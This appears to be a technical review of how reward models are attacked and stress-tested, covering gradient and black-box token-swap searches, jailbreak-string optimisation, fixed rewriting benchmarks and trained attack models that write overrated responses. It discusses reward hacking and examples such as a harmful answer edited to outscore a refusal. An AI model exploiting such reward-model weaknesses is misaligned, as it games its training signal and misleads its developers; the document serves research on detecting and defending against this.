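
Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a later method first built to find strings that make chatbots answer harmful requests, relies less on the gradient estimate. As *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes it, GCG starts from an arbitrary string of fixed length and uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising replacements at each position. It then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Suppose the swap above has a predicted gain of 0.36 but a real gain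 of 0.05, while another has a predicted gain of 0.30 and a real gain of 0.41. An attacker who relies only on the estimate picks the first swap, whereas GCG picks the second. A poor estimate makes GCG waste some runs on bad swaps, but those runs show that the swaps are bad.

### GCG against a reward model

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, applied GCG to a reward model with 2 billion parameters. They first ran an exhaustive search, which needs no gradients. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" they scored every token in the vocabulary, about 256,000 of them, as a complete answer. "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.56.

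Longer answers are too numerous to search exhaustively, so the search for them used GCG. Among answers of two or three tokens, the highest score was 9.45, for "LIFE" next to the double asterisks that mark bold text. For the question about the best thing ever, now without the one-word limit, a search that started from a row of x's ended at a string beginning "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**", which scored 9.68. A search that started from three sensible sentences about the question being subjective ended at a very different string, also ungrammatical, which scored 9.34. For the question about the worst thing ever, one result ended with "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.52.

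These strings show what kind of text the reward model overrates. They don't measure its robustness, because there was no better answer for them to outscore and no limit on how far the search could go. Christian and colleagues also found that the original GCG tends to get stuck in loops on very short strings and had to modify it, so a GCG run can easily fail because of GCG itself.

### Relaxations, and why they can succeed on nothing

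A relaxation attack runs gradient steps on a continuous stand-in for the text, then converts the result to real tokens. The simplest version moves the embeddings freely and rounds only at the end. The other common version assigns probabilities to the vocabulary at each position and feeds the model a blend of the embeddings, so a position that is 70% "good" and 30% "fine" gets 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times that of "fine". The optimiser adjusts the probabilities, and at the end the attacker takes the most likely token in each position.

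Rounding to a real token, the last step, can erase the gain from the earlier steps. Suppose a response scores 2.0 with the first token from the worked swap and 1.9 with the second. The point halfway between the two tokens is (0.7, 0.65). Training included no inputs like that, so nothing constrained the reward model's score there, and it might be 5. An attack on embeddings would then appear to gain 3 points, but rounding leads back to one of the two tokens and the gain disappears. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) reports that early attackers already rounded to real word vectors because methods taken directly from computer vision gave meaningless results.

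Some attacks change the embeddings of a prompt without converting them back to text. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) attacked the chatbot Llama 2 7B by taking gradient steps on the embeddings of harmful requests. The success rate was 18.6% with one step and 49.3% with ten. This weakness is real and could matter to someone who has the weights and can feed in any vectors, but a policy can't do that because it outputs only tokens.

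Ebrahimi and colleagues also found early evidence that robustness to embedding noise transfers poorly to attacks that change the text itself. Their attack succeeded 98.2% of the time against a classifier trained without any defense. Training on noisy embeddings reduced the success rate to 87.4%, while training on real character flips reduced it to 69.3%.

### Steps to success

Tamber and colleagues gave their reward models an actual ranking to get wrong, with 300 rejected responses that each had to overtake a chosen one. They used beam search throughout, for up to 512 steps, and varied where the candidate edits came from:

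- Simple string edits, such as typos, stray characters and repeated or transposed words.
- Token swaps that HotFlip's gradient estimate ranks highest.
- Swaps that a masked language model proposes. Such a model learns to fill in blanked-out words, so its proposals tend to fit the context.

Only the HotFlip version needs the reward model's weights. The other two need nothing but scores. Against the 3-billion-parameter reward model with no adversarial training, the results were:

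| Source of edits | Attacks that succeeded | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple string edits | 93.3% | 97.9 |
| HotFlip | 95.3% | 93.8 |
| Masked language model | 99.3% | 48.6 |

The black-box swaps needed about half as many steps as the gradient-guided ones, and HotFlip barely beat random-looking typos. In image attacks, by contrast, an attacker with gradients is normally the stronger one. The result doesn't hold for all text models either. Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on a retriever, a model that finds documents to match a search query, and HotFlip needed 16 steps while the masked language model needed 34. On a reranker, which sorts the documents that a retriever has found, HotFlip needed 62 steps and the masked language model 88. A likely explanation is that reward models have learned to give fluent prose higher scores. Each HotFlip swap would then incur a penalty for making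 the text stranger, which a swap that fits the context avoids. Some of the masked model's steps also replace a whole word, whereas HotFlip replaces one token at a time.

Steps to success is the closest measure text has to minimal distortion. Both measure how much change it takes to produce a given failure. If every step changes one token, a success after 49 steps shows that an error exists within an L₀ distance of 49, or less if the search changed the same token twice. The arithmetic is also similar, since the number of steps is roughly the gap between the two scores divided by the average gain per edit.

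A reward model can get a higher count by resisting each edit better or by starting with a wider gap between good and bad answers. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of reward models whose developers used 26 million preference pairs and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter version lasted 180 steps on average against the masked language model's swaps, compared with 140 for the best adversarially trained 3-billion model whose count they report. Either explanation could account for this. Tamber and colleagues don't report the gaps, so it's unclear which is right. Model size doesn't explain the high count, since the 1-billion and 8-billion versions lasted 111 and 118 steps.

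The share of a text that one step changes also depends on the text's length. Forty-nine swaps change a small part of a long essay but most of a 60-token answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their limit as a percentage of the text. One of the string-edit examples that Tamber and colleagues print took 4,295 manipulations, far more than 512, so either a step could contain several edits or that example had a bigger budget.

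The choice of prompts also affects the count. Tamber and colleagues kept only prompts that every model in the study ranked correctly, so adding one weak reward model could change which prompts all the others are tested on.

### Budgets and failed runs

The success rate alone is not enough because it depends on the amount of search, as Tamber and colleagues show in an appendix. They attacked two versions of the retriever with string edits, once with 8 beams, 8 variants per beam and 128 steps, and once with 16 beams, 16 variants per beam and 512 steps. The larger search can score sixteen times as many candidates.

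| Retriever | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained on string edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Training seems to have nearly solved the problem under the smaller search, but most attacks on the trained model succeed under the larger one. The 9.3% figure therefore means very little unless the search budget is reported with it. This is why Tamber and colleagues chose a large budget and compared step counts. That choice requires a lot of compute, as the HotFlip attacks on a single reward model took about 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card.

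The attack budget also affects step counts, because a failed run has no step at which it succeeded. Tamber and colleagues say in their text that they record such a run as 512 steps, but the caption of their results table describes the mean as the average for a successful attack. If the means do count failures as 512, successful runs against the undefended reward model averaged about 68 steps for string edits, 73 for HotFlip and 45 for the masked language model. The masked language model still needs the fewest steps, but HotFlip now needs slightly more than string edits.

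The figures fit this reading better. String edits against one heavily trained reward model succeeded only 30.3% of the time, with a mean of 403 steps. If that mean covered only the successes, a typical success would have come about four fifths of the way through the search, which is possible but odd. If failures were logged as 512 steps, the successes would have averaged about 152.

On that reading, failed runs account for most of the mean step count on well-defended models. String edits took 276 steps on average against the reward model that combined several kinds of training, and about 191 of those would come from failed runs. Doubling the limit to 1,024 would raise the mean to about 467 even if no more attacks succeeded. Successful attacks would take only about twice as many steps as on the undefended model (135 against 68), whereas the published means differ by a factor of nearly three.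 A median would be safer because, as long as more than half the attacks succeed, it doesn't depend on the number of steps assigned to failures.

### Training against one attack, testing with another

Tamber and colleagues then trained the same 3-billion-parameter model against various kinds of change and attacked it with all of them. Each cell below gives the success rate for training at medium strength, with mean steps in brackets. The last column reports a separate test with injected sentences.

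| Training against | String edits | HotFlip | Masked model | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| String edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Injected sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
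| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| All but paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on typos helps against HotFlip, and training on HotFlip helps against typos, so the two attacks seem to exploit some of the same weaknesses. Much less of the benefit carries over to attacks that use the masked language model. Under the strongest HotFlip training, HotFlip's success rate fell to 42.0%, while the masked model's stayed at 89.7%. A developer who both trained and tested against gradient-guided swaps would see a large improvement, but an attacker could get around most of it by making the edits read better. Some image defences likewise held up only against the attacks their designers had in mind.

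Paraphrase training did little to protect against any of the swap attacks, perhaps because paraphrases preserve fluency and meaning, and these attacks mostly preserve neither.

Preference accuracy hardly registers any of this. Averaged over two benchmarks, it was between 62.7% and 63.4% for every model in the table.

The 2.33% in the injection column doesn't mean that reward models are forty times safer from injected sentences than from swaps, because the injection test had a much lower bar for success and used a much weaker attack. Any rise in the chosen response's score counted as a failure, even if the edited response didn't overtake another, and the attack didn't search against the reward model. An attacker who searched for the best sentence to insert would presumably do a lot better.

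The failures it does find are hard to excuse, though. In one, the reward model gave the chosen response, a polite refusal, a higher score after a line was added at the top announcing that the system had been jailbroken. Training on embedding noise did not reliably prevent such failures. At both the weakest and strongest noise settings, the injection failure rate was about 4%, higher than with no adversarial training.

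### Is the edited response still worse?

Nobody checked whether the rejected responses were still the worse ones after the search, which may have made hundreds of edits.

This hardly matters for typos, because text with a hundred of them is garbage. HotFlip's output is mostly nonsense too. The doubt concerns the masked language model's edits, which Tamber and colleagues describe as much more readable and which produced the most striking result. One of their examples shows the problem. The prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one complies in eight steps. The attack edited only the text from step 6 onwards, and after 195 swaps the rejected response outscored the refusal. By then, its ending warned that distributing the tool could be dangerous and stated that "It can not be allowed because generating racist contents illegal".

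The search raised the score by making a harmful answer sound more like a refusal. The answer still contained steps 1 to 5, so most annotators would surely prefer the clean refusal, and the attack probably still counts as a success. But part of the increase was deserved, as it would be if a swap corrected a factual mistake.

If token swaps aren't checked for validity, the measured step count can be too high or too low. A poor search raises it, and an invalid success lowers it. The count therefore doesn't bound robustness in either direction, whereas an image attack gives a sound upper bound.

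A simple fix is to show the final pair from each successful attack to people or a judge model, and count the success only if they still prefer the chosen response. For the masked language model's attacks on the undefended reward model, this would have required 298 comparisons, which is very little work next to a day of computing. Disagreement between judges would again be a problem, but most of these pairs should be much easier to judge than two nearly identical responses.

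### Would a policy write such text?

Even a valid error matters for training only if the policy can find it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) has some evidence from a related setting, attacks on language models that act as judges and answer yes or no. It compares the perplexity of three-token suffixes from GCG with that of strings its own method samples from a model's ordinary output. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the average probability the model gives each token. GCG's suffixes had perplexities of a million to a hundred million, while the sampled strings had perplexities between 1 and 100.

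At a perplexity of a million, a three-token suffix has a probability of about one in 10¹⁸. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward advantage of about 41τ would offset that, where τ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This advantage is huge at τ = 1, but less than one point at τ = 0.02, a value that Tamber and colleagues used. Sampling therefore protects the reward model more than the penalty does, because a policy learns only from responses it writes, and it would practically never write this one unless earlier training had made parts of it more likely. At a perplexity of 100, the suffix has a probability of about one in a million, so a long training run could produce it.

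If so, gradient-guided swaps find real errors, but mostly on text that a policy is unlikely to produce. More fluent swaps come closer to what a policy might write, but their successes are also the ones that most need checking.

Tamber and colleagues then tested this more directly by training policies. They built 8-billion-parameter reward models with no adversarial training and with the combined training at medium and high strength. They used each to train a policy of the same size with reinforcement learning, under two KL penalty settings. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the policies' answers on 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders.

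It preferred the policies trained against the more robust reward models. At the weaker penalty, the high-strength version won 46.5% of comparisons and lost 42.5%, and at the stronger penalty it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. These differences are statistically significant but small, about 0.1 or less on a scale from −2 to 2. Training with the undefended reward model had already improved the original language model by 0.21 to 0.29 on that scale. Policies trained against more robust reward models also drifted less from the starting point, which Tamber and colleagues interpret as a sign of less reward hacking. They did not track a gold reward during training, so they could not check whether quality fell while the score rose.

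There is decent evidence that the gains from adversarial training did not come only from more accurate reward models. Medium-strength training raised average preference accuracy from 66.9% to 67.8%. The high-strength model scored only 67.1%, and its loss on ordinary preference pairs was slightly worse than the undefended model's, yet its policies won by about the same margin.

The experiment is weaker evidence for steps to success as a measure of robustness. The policies from medium-strength and high-strength training did not differ significantly in the judge's evaluations, although the extra training was meant to make the reward model harder to attack. The step counts also come from the 3-billion-parameter models, while the policy comparisons used the 8-billion-parameter ones. Tamber and colleagues did not compare a reward model's step count with the quality of the policy it trained, so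 the experiment does not show whether a model that takes 276 steps to attack successfully makes a better training target than one that takes 98.

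## Fixed tests that rewrite or corrupt the responses

In a fixed test, the evaluator decides in advance how to edit the text, applies the same edits to every preference pair, and counts how often the reward model still ranks the chosen response first. This avoids the long search that a token-swap attack requires. Tamber and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they injected sentences into the text. The edits don't depend on the scores of the model under test, so anyone can run the test on a new reward model and compare the result with earlier ones.

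Some fixed tests use edits that shouldn't affect which response is better, so a changed ranking is a failure of invariance. Others test sensitivity by pairing a good response with a damaged one and checking that the damaged one scores lower.

### Rewriting both responses

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. The transformations fall into three groups:

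- Controlled transformations put the text into a template and leave its wording alone. One adds ten quotation marks at each end, and another copies the chosen response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- Naturalistic transformations imitate noise that occurs in practice. They include typos, paraphrases by a language model, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back.
- Domain-targeted transformations apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts. One renames the variables in a Python program, and another wraps a harmful request in a known jailbreak prompt.

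Wu and colleagues mainly score rankings instead of raw rewards because few edits are perfectly neutral. An answer wrapped in twenty quotation marks means the same as before but looks worse, so a lower score may be correct. But if both responses get the quotation marks, both look equally worse, and the better answer is still better. The edit therefore only has to affect both responses equally, even if it changes their quality.

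The ten reward models tested came from the top of the RewardBench ranking. Seven output a score and have between 3 billion and about 30 billion parameters. The other three are language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters that read both responses and pick the better one. Large and small models of both types lost similar amounts of accuracy. For 18 of the 28 transformations, the scoring model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the best of the seven.

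The clearest result comes from the math problems in RewardBench, where every chosen solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and every rejected solution gives it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore rank these pairs correctly without checking any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. This edit doesn't have the validity problems of synonym swaps, because changing the format doesn't change whether an answer is correct.

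Under some transformations, accuracy fell below 50%. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so these edits must have pushed the model towards the wrong response rather than just adding noise. In some cases, a person might hesitate too. One transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. The programs run exactly as before, but the two responses are edited differently, so the argument for scoring rankings doesn't apply.

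The naturalistic edits are less certain to preserve meaning. For back-translation, speech transcription and word deletion, Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new text, well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues needed for word substitutions. Wu and colleagues say their machine-made edits looked reasonable in small manual checks, but deleting a random word will sometimes remove a "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence.

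### Accuracy drop and flipped pairs

Wu and colleagues define robustness as an unchanged ranking, but the figure they report is the drop in accuracy, which can hide many changed rankings. Suppose a reward model ranks 95 of 100 pairs correctly before an edit and 80 after it. The drop is 15 points. Perhaps 15 pairs turned wrong and nothing else changed. But perhaps 20 pairs turned wrong and the 5 that had been wrong turned right, in which case 25 rankings flipped. In general,

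flipped pairs = accuracy drop + 2 × pairs that turned right

so the drop is only the smallest number of flips that fits the data. For a less accurate model, the true number can be far higher. If accuracy goes from 71% to 54%, the share of flipped pairs could be anything from 17% to 75%.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of accuracy changing by less than the share of pairs that flip, although the cause was training, not rewriting. It compares a reward model's rankings before and after its developers trained it on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on that dataset rose 17 points, from 57% to 74%, but 34% of the pairs flipped, 26% from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong.

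The accuracy drop also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. A reward model that scored responses at random would be right half the time before and after any edit, so its drop would be about zero. This makes it harder to judge the training method that Wu and colleagues propose. They minimise

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the rating of response y in the training data, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets how strongly training penalises different scores for the two. They call this regularised training and use α = 10. For comparison, they also trained a model by data augmentation, which simply adds the paraphrases as extra examples with the same ratings.

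| Category | Training | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Chat | Augmented | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| Chat | Regularised | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | Augmented | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| Chat Hard | Regularised | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
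| Safety | Augmented | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| Safety | Regularised | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| Reasoning | Augmented | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| Reasoning | Regularised | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

Regularised training roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to transformed pairs on both chat categories, but partly by lowering accuracy on the original pairs. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on the transformed pairs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, lower accuracy on the originals accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction. On Safety, it accounts for the whole reduction, because accuracy on the transformed pairs also fell.

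Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a robust but inaccurate reward model would be useless. They prefer to judge quality by accuracy on the transformed pairs, since models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. Overfitting is more of a concern for the leading public models than for these three, which Wu and colleagues trained on a different dataset. Even by their preferred measure, accuracy rises by 3 to 4 points in three categories, a real gain but much less impressive than halving the drop in accuracy.

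On Chat Hard, training on paraphrases barely changed the drop under paraphrasing (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), but it cut the drop under all the other transformations from 17.1 to 8.9. On Reasoning, the drop under paraphrasing rose slightly. One possible reason is that a paraphrase sometimes removes the subtle mistake that made the rejected response worse, and training can't fix such a pair. Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training helped little against searched attacks.

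### Testing for a loss of confidence

A small drop on a few hundred pairs could be due to chance, and a count of flips ignores pairs that almost flipped. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a hypothesis test that uses the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one, which the paper calls the model's confidence. If an edit shrinks the gap between two scores from 3 to 1, the ranking stays the same, but confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.73.

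For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. To check whether the mean could have arisen by chance, they use a permutation test. If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they flip the signs at random many times and recompute the test statistic each time. If B is the number of random versions and c is the number whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, then

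p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 999 random versions, of which 4 match or exceed the real result, p is 0.005.

Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If ten edits had no effect on a model, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It finds the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are no greater than 0.05 × k / 10, then flags the results within that limit. For k = 4, the limit is 0.02. Zang and colleagues adapt the procedure by relaxing the limit for groups of edits in which real effects seem common. If they estimate that half the edits in a group have no effect, the limit for that group doubles to 0.04.

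They audited 26 reward models with five edits to the prompts and five to the responses, using pairs from RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark. On the chat pairs, their table shows a significant loss of confidence for 22 of the 26 models under at least one edit, but their text says 80.7%, which would be 21 models. Translating the responses affected 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms affected 20. Extra spaces around punctuation affected three, and formatting that emphasised the instructions affected two.

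These results don't all show the same weakness. A model may lose confidence after translation because it is weaker in the other language, and replacing words with synonyms often changes the meaning. Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models rely more on matching words than on meaning. Their results fit that explanation, but would also fit a mixture of poor translations, bad synonyms and weak skills in the other languages.

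The effect size can also mislead. If an edit lowers confidence by 0.02 on half the pairs and doesn't change the rest, the mean drop and the standard deviation are both 0.01, so the effect size is 1. Another edit might lower confidence by 0.6 on a fifth of the pairs, enough to flip many of them, and not change the rest. The mean drop is then 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the effect size is only 0.5, even though this edit does far more damage.

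The correction also makes models hard to compare. The audit flags one model for an effect size of 0.109 but not another for 0.192, presumably because the limits depend on how many other tests a model fails.

Like the accuracy drop, the test can miss a model's sensitivity to an edit, because gains and losses of confidence cancel out in the mean. It is also one-sided, so it ignores edits that raise confidence. When Zang and colleagues reformatted responses with headings and lists, the confidence of one Skywork model rose with an effect size of 0.489, larger than many of the losses the audit flags. A model that responds so strongly to formatting is not invariant, even if the change favours the correct response.

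### Edits that raise both scores

Both methods use only the gap between the two scores in a pair. Suppose wrapping an answer in quotation marks adds a point to its score. If the evaluator edits both responses, both gain a point, so the gap is unchanged and the test records no failure. But a policy can write an answer with or without the quotation marks, and it would learn to add them for the extra point. Wu and colleagues found that some edits with little effect on accuracy changed the raw rewards drastically, which is one reason they describe their accuracy results as a lower bound on the problem.

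Revel and colleagues estimate how many points such properties add to a reward model's score, which they call feature imprint. They had GPT-4 Turbo label responses for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the labels while allowing for differences between prompts. The estimates were 2.09 points for harmlessness and 0.81 for eloquence. If the estimate for eloquence is right, the policy can raise its score by writing eloquently, whether or not the answer is helpful. But the regression compares existing responses, and the eloquent ones may also be better in ways that the 19 labels miss.

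To test the reward model on edited text, Revel and colleagues then had a small language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone. They kept the pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness hadn't changed. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant link to pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the rewrite and incorrectly after it. The odds of such a flip rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen response became less positive, and by 1.12 when the rejected response became more positive. These effects are small, since a factor of 1.13 would raise a 10% flip rate to about 11.2%. The study also covers only one reward model, with 435 million parameters, so it supports using feature imprint to find suspicious features more than to measure robustness.

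### Padding and reordering chains of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, and an aggregation rule, such as taking the mean, turns the step scores into one score. Because the score is meant to track correctness and not style, an evaluator can compare an edited chain directly with its original. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, did this for 1,000 mathematics problems. They had a language model write five solutions to each problem and insert a plausible error into half of them. After filtering, they had 4,687 chains, which they edited in three ways:

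- Step inflation adds steps that restate or recheck earlier ones.
- Reordering moves steps around without putting any step before one it depends on.
- Confidence markers add phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

None of these edits should change whether the final answer is correct. The score-inflation rate is the share of chains whose score rises by more than 10%. Shihab and colleagues also measure how much the correlation between score and correctness falls. If padding raised every score by the same amount, that correlation would stay the same, but a policy would still learn to pad its answers.

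Padding can raise a mean by simple arithmetic. If k steps have an average score of r̄ and the evaluator inserts m steps with an average score of q̄, the mean changes by

change = m / (k + m) × (q̄ − r̄)

If a chain has four steps that average 0.6, adding two restatements that score 0.9 each raises the mean step score from 0.6 to 0.7, even if the chain contains an error. If the chain were instead scored by its lowest step, adding steps could never raise its score, as long as the original steps kept theirs.

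The five process reward models had different weaknesses:

| Process reward model | Original correlation | Padding: correlation lost | Padding: scores inflated | Reordering: correlation lost | Reordering: scores inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 22.4% | 0.152 | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 47.6% | 0.035 | 21.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 11.8% | 0.115 | 30.2% |
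| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 38.8% | 0.049 | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | 1.9% | −0.014 | 1.4% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores matched correctness best on the original chains, but padding inflated nearly half of them. Math-Shepherd and the Skywork model were more vulnerable to reordering. RLHFlow-PRM looks robust only because its scores had little relation to correctness even on the original chains. Confidence markers had much less effect, and no model's correlation fell by more than 0.020.

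The inflation rates need careful interpretation because the 10% threshold is relative to the original score. A rise from 0.020 to 0.023 counts the same as a rise from 0.60 to 0.69, although only the second would have much effect on a policy trained on these scores.

Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering as noise that is unrelated to correctness. If the noise has standard deviation σₙ and the original scores have standard deviation σₛ, then

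new correlation = old correlation × σₛ / √(σₛ² + σₙ²)

Noise could explain the fall in Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229 only if it varied about a third more than the original scores did. The paper's plot of the scores suggests a different explanation, because reordering raised the scores of incorrect chains and left those of correct chains roughly unchanged. This shift is worse than noise because it favours wrong answers.

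Three annotators checked 500 of the edited chains and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, compared with 3.6% of the padded chains and 1.1% of those with confidence markers. Shihab and colleagues say they removed invalid chains, but the annotators saw only a sample, so others probably remain. A reward model should give a lower score to a correct solution whose logic has been scrambled, and this could account for some of the lost correlation. It doesn't explain well why a third of Math-Shepherd's scores went up.

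### Answers that should lose

Invariance tests don't show whether a reward model detects real faults, so an evaluator also needs pairs in which the difference matters. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, Contrast Instructions, which uses pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one pair has a question about what RAM stands for in computing and another about ROM. Given the RAM question, "Random Access Memory" should score higher than "Read-Only Memory". Shen and colleagues call this response consistency. They also measure instruction consistency, which requires the same answer to score higher with its own question than with the other one.

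They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets, which covered question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The models averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, about the same as guessing. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, reached 82.8% and 81.7%. On ordinary preference pairs from the same datasets, the models averaged 75.6% accuracy. They probably did better on these because both responses in an ordinary pair usually address the prompt, so a model can learn to pick the better one without learning to check that it answers the question.

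The poor result for instruction consistency is less damaging than it looks, because training on preference pairs never compares scores across prompts. If the model added 5 points to every response to the ROM question, the training loss would be the same, but "Random Access Memory" might score higher as an answer to that question than to the one it correctly answers. The 53.6% for response consistency is more worrying because that test compares two answers to the same prompt, as training does.

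RewardHackBench, introduced in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to tricks that a policy might learn. It contains 1,203 pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one, in 13 categories. Two New York lawyers drafted or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance for 784 of the pairs. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one fault, such as fake authority, a missing reasoning step or a missing but necessary caveat. Law students reviewed the pairs under the lawyers' supervision. The faulty answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones, which rules out a general preference for length as the main reason for errors. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark and cover off-topic answers and polished but faulty ones.

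The gold-preference rate is preference accuracy on this deliberately difficult set. On the 967 test pairs, eight reward models scored between 67.53% and 84.07%. Five of the eight fell below 50% in at least one category. The worst result was for removed caveats, where GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored the good answer above the overconfident legal advice only 21.43% of the time.

Most of the other results below 50% could be chance. Judging from the percentages, the categories contain between 46 and 134 test pairs. With 70 pairs, a model that guessed would often score anywhere between 38% and 62%. Only two of the ten results below 50% are clearly outside the range of guessing. One is the 21.43% (15 of 70 pairs), and the other is a small Skywork model's 33.87% (21 of 62) on one of the fake-authority categories. A result of 50% is still poor when one answer contains a planted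 fault, but it doesn't show that the model prefers the fault.

### What a fixed list of edits leaves out

Fixed tests take very little compute. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so scoring both responses under all 28 reWordBench transformations would take at most about 167,000 runs of the reward model, and fewer in practice because many transformations apply only to some pairs. A single failed attack in Tamber and colleagues' searches could take 131,000 runs. Fixed tests also need no access to weights or gradients, and two laboratories that use the same edited text should get the same result.

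Evaluators usually report an average over edits, but an optimiser searches for the edit that works best. If each of 28 edits flips the ranking of 10% of the pairs, the average is 10%, but the share of pairs that flip under at least one edit could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Evaluators could calculate that share from the same results by counting a pair as robust only if its ranking stays the same under every edit that applies to it. AutoAttack applies the same rule to images across four attacks. The result would still cover only the edits tested.

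Developers can also train reward models on examples like those in the test. Shen and colleagues did this with examples in the format of Contrast Instructions. Consistency improved greatly, a gain they call unfair, but ordinary preference accuracy hardly changed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RM-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of general preference data and pairs from RewardHackBench's training set. Its gold-preference rate on the categories they had targeted rose from 67.87% to 84.48%, but its accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose only from 44.41% to 47.88%.

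The method that gives *HARVE* its name needs even less effort. Liu and colleagues took pairs in which the faulty response had scored higher, averaged the difference between the vectors representing the two responses, and reduced that difference's weight in the score. They did this for three or four of each model's worst categories, without further training. In their table, the gold-preference rate on new pairs from those categories rose by an average of 24 points, although their text gives 21.1.

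These gains were measured on pairs the method had not used, so the edited models got better at detecting those particular tricks. But on the remaining categories, the rate rose by only about 1 point on average and fell for three of the eight models.

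## Attack models that write bad responses with high scores

Fixed edits and token swaps both start from an existing response. An evaluator can also train a language model, or steer one as it writes, to produce responses from scratch that the reward model overrates. The evaluator then measures how often this attack model succeeds. The attack model is in much the same position as a policy under training.

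A newly written response has no label, so the evaluator needs a way to establish that it is bad. Rewarding an attack model only for high scores isn't enough, because the model might learn to write good answers.

### How Adv-RM trains its attack model

Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, starts from an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes responses to a set of prompts. Reinforcement learning then makes responses more likely if they earn a high attack reward:

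- If r₁(x, y) > T(x), the attack reward is r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y).
- Otherwise, it is r₁(x, y) minus a large constant.

Here r₁ is the reward model under attack (the target), r₂ is the second reward model, and T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12.

With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.5 with the target and −3 with the second reward model earns a reward of 1.5 + 30 = 31.5. A good response that scores 1.5 with both earns 1.5 − 15 = −13.5. The attack model therefore learns to write text that the target scores above average and the second reward model scores very low.

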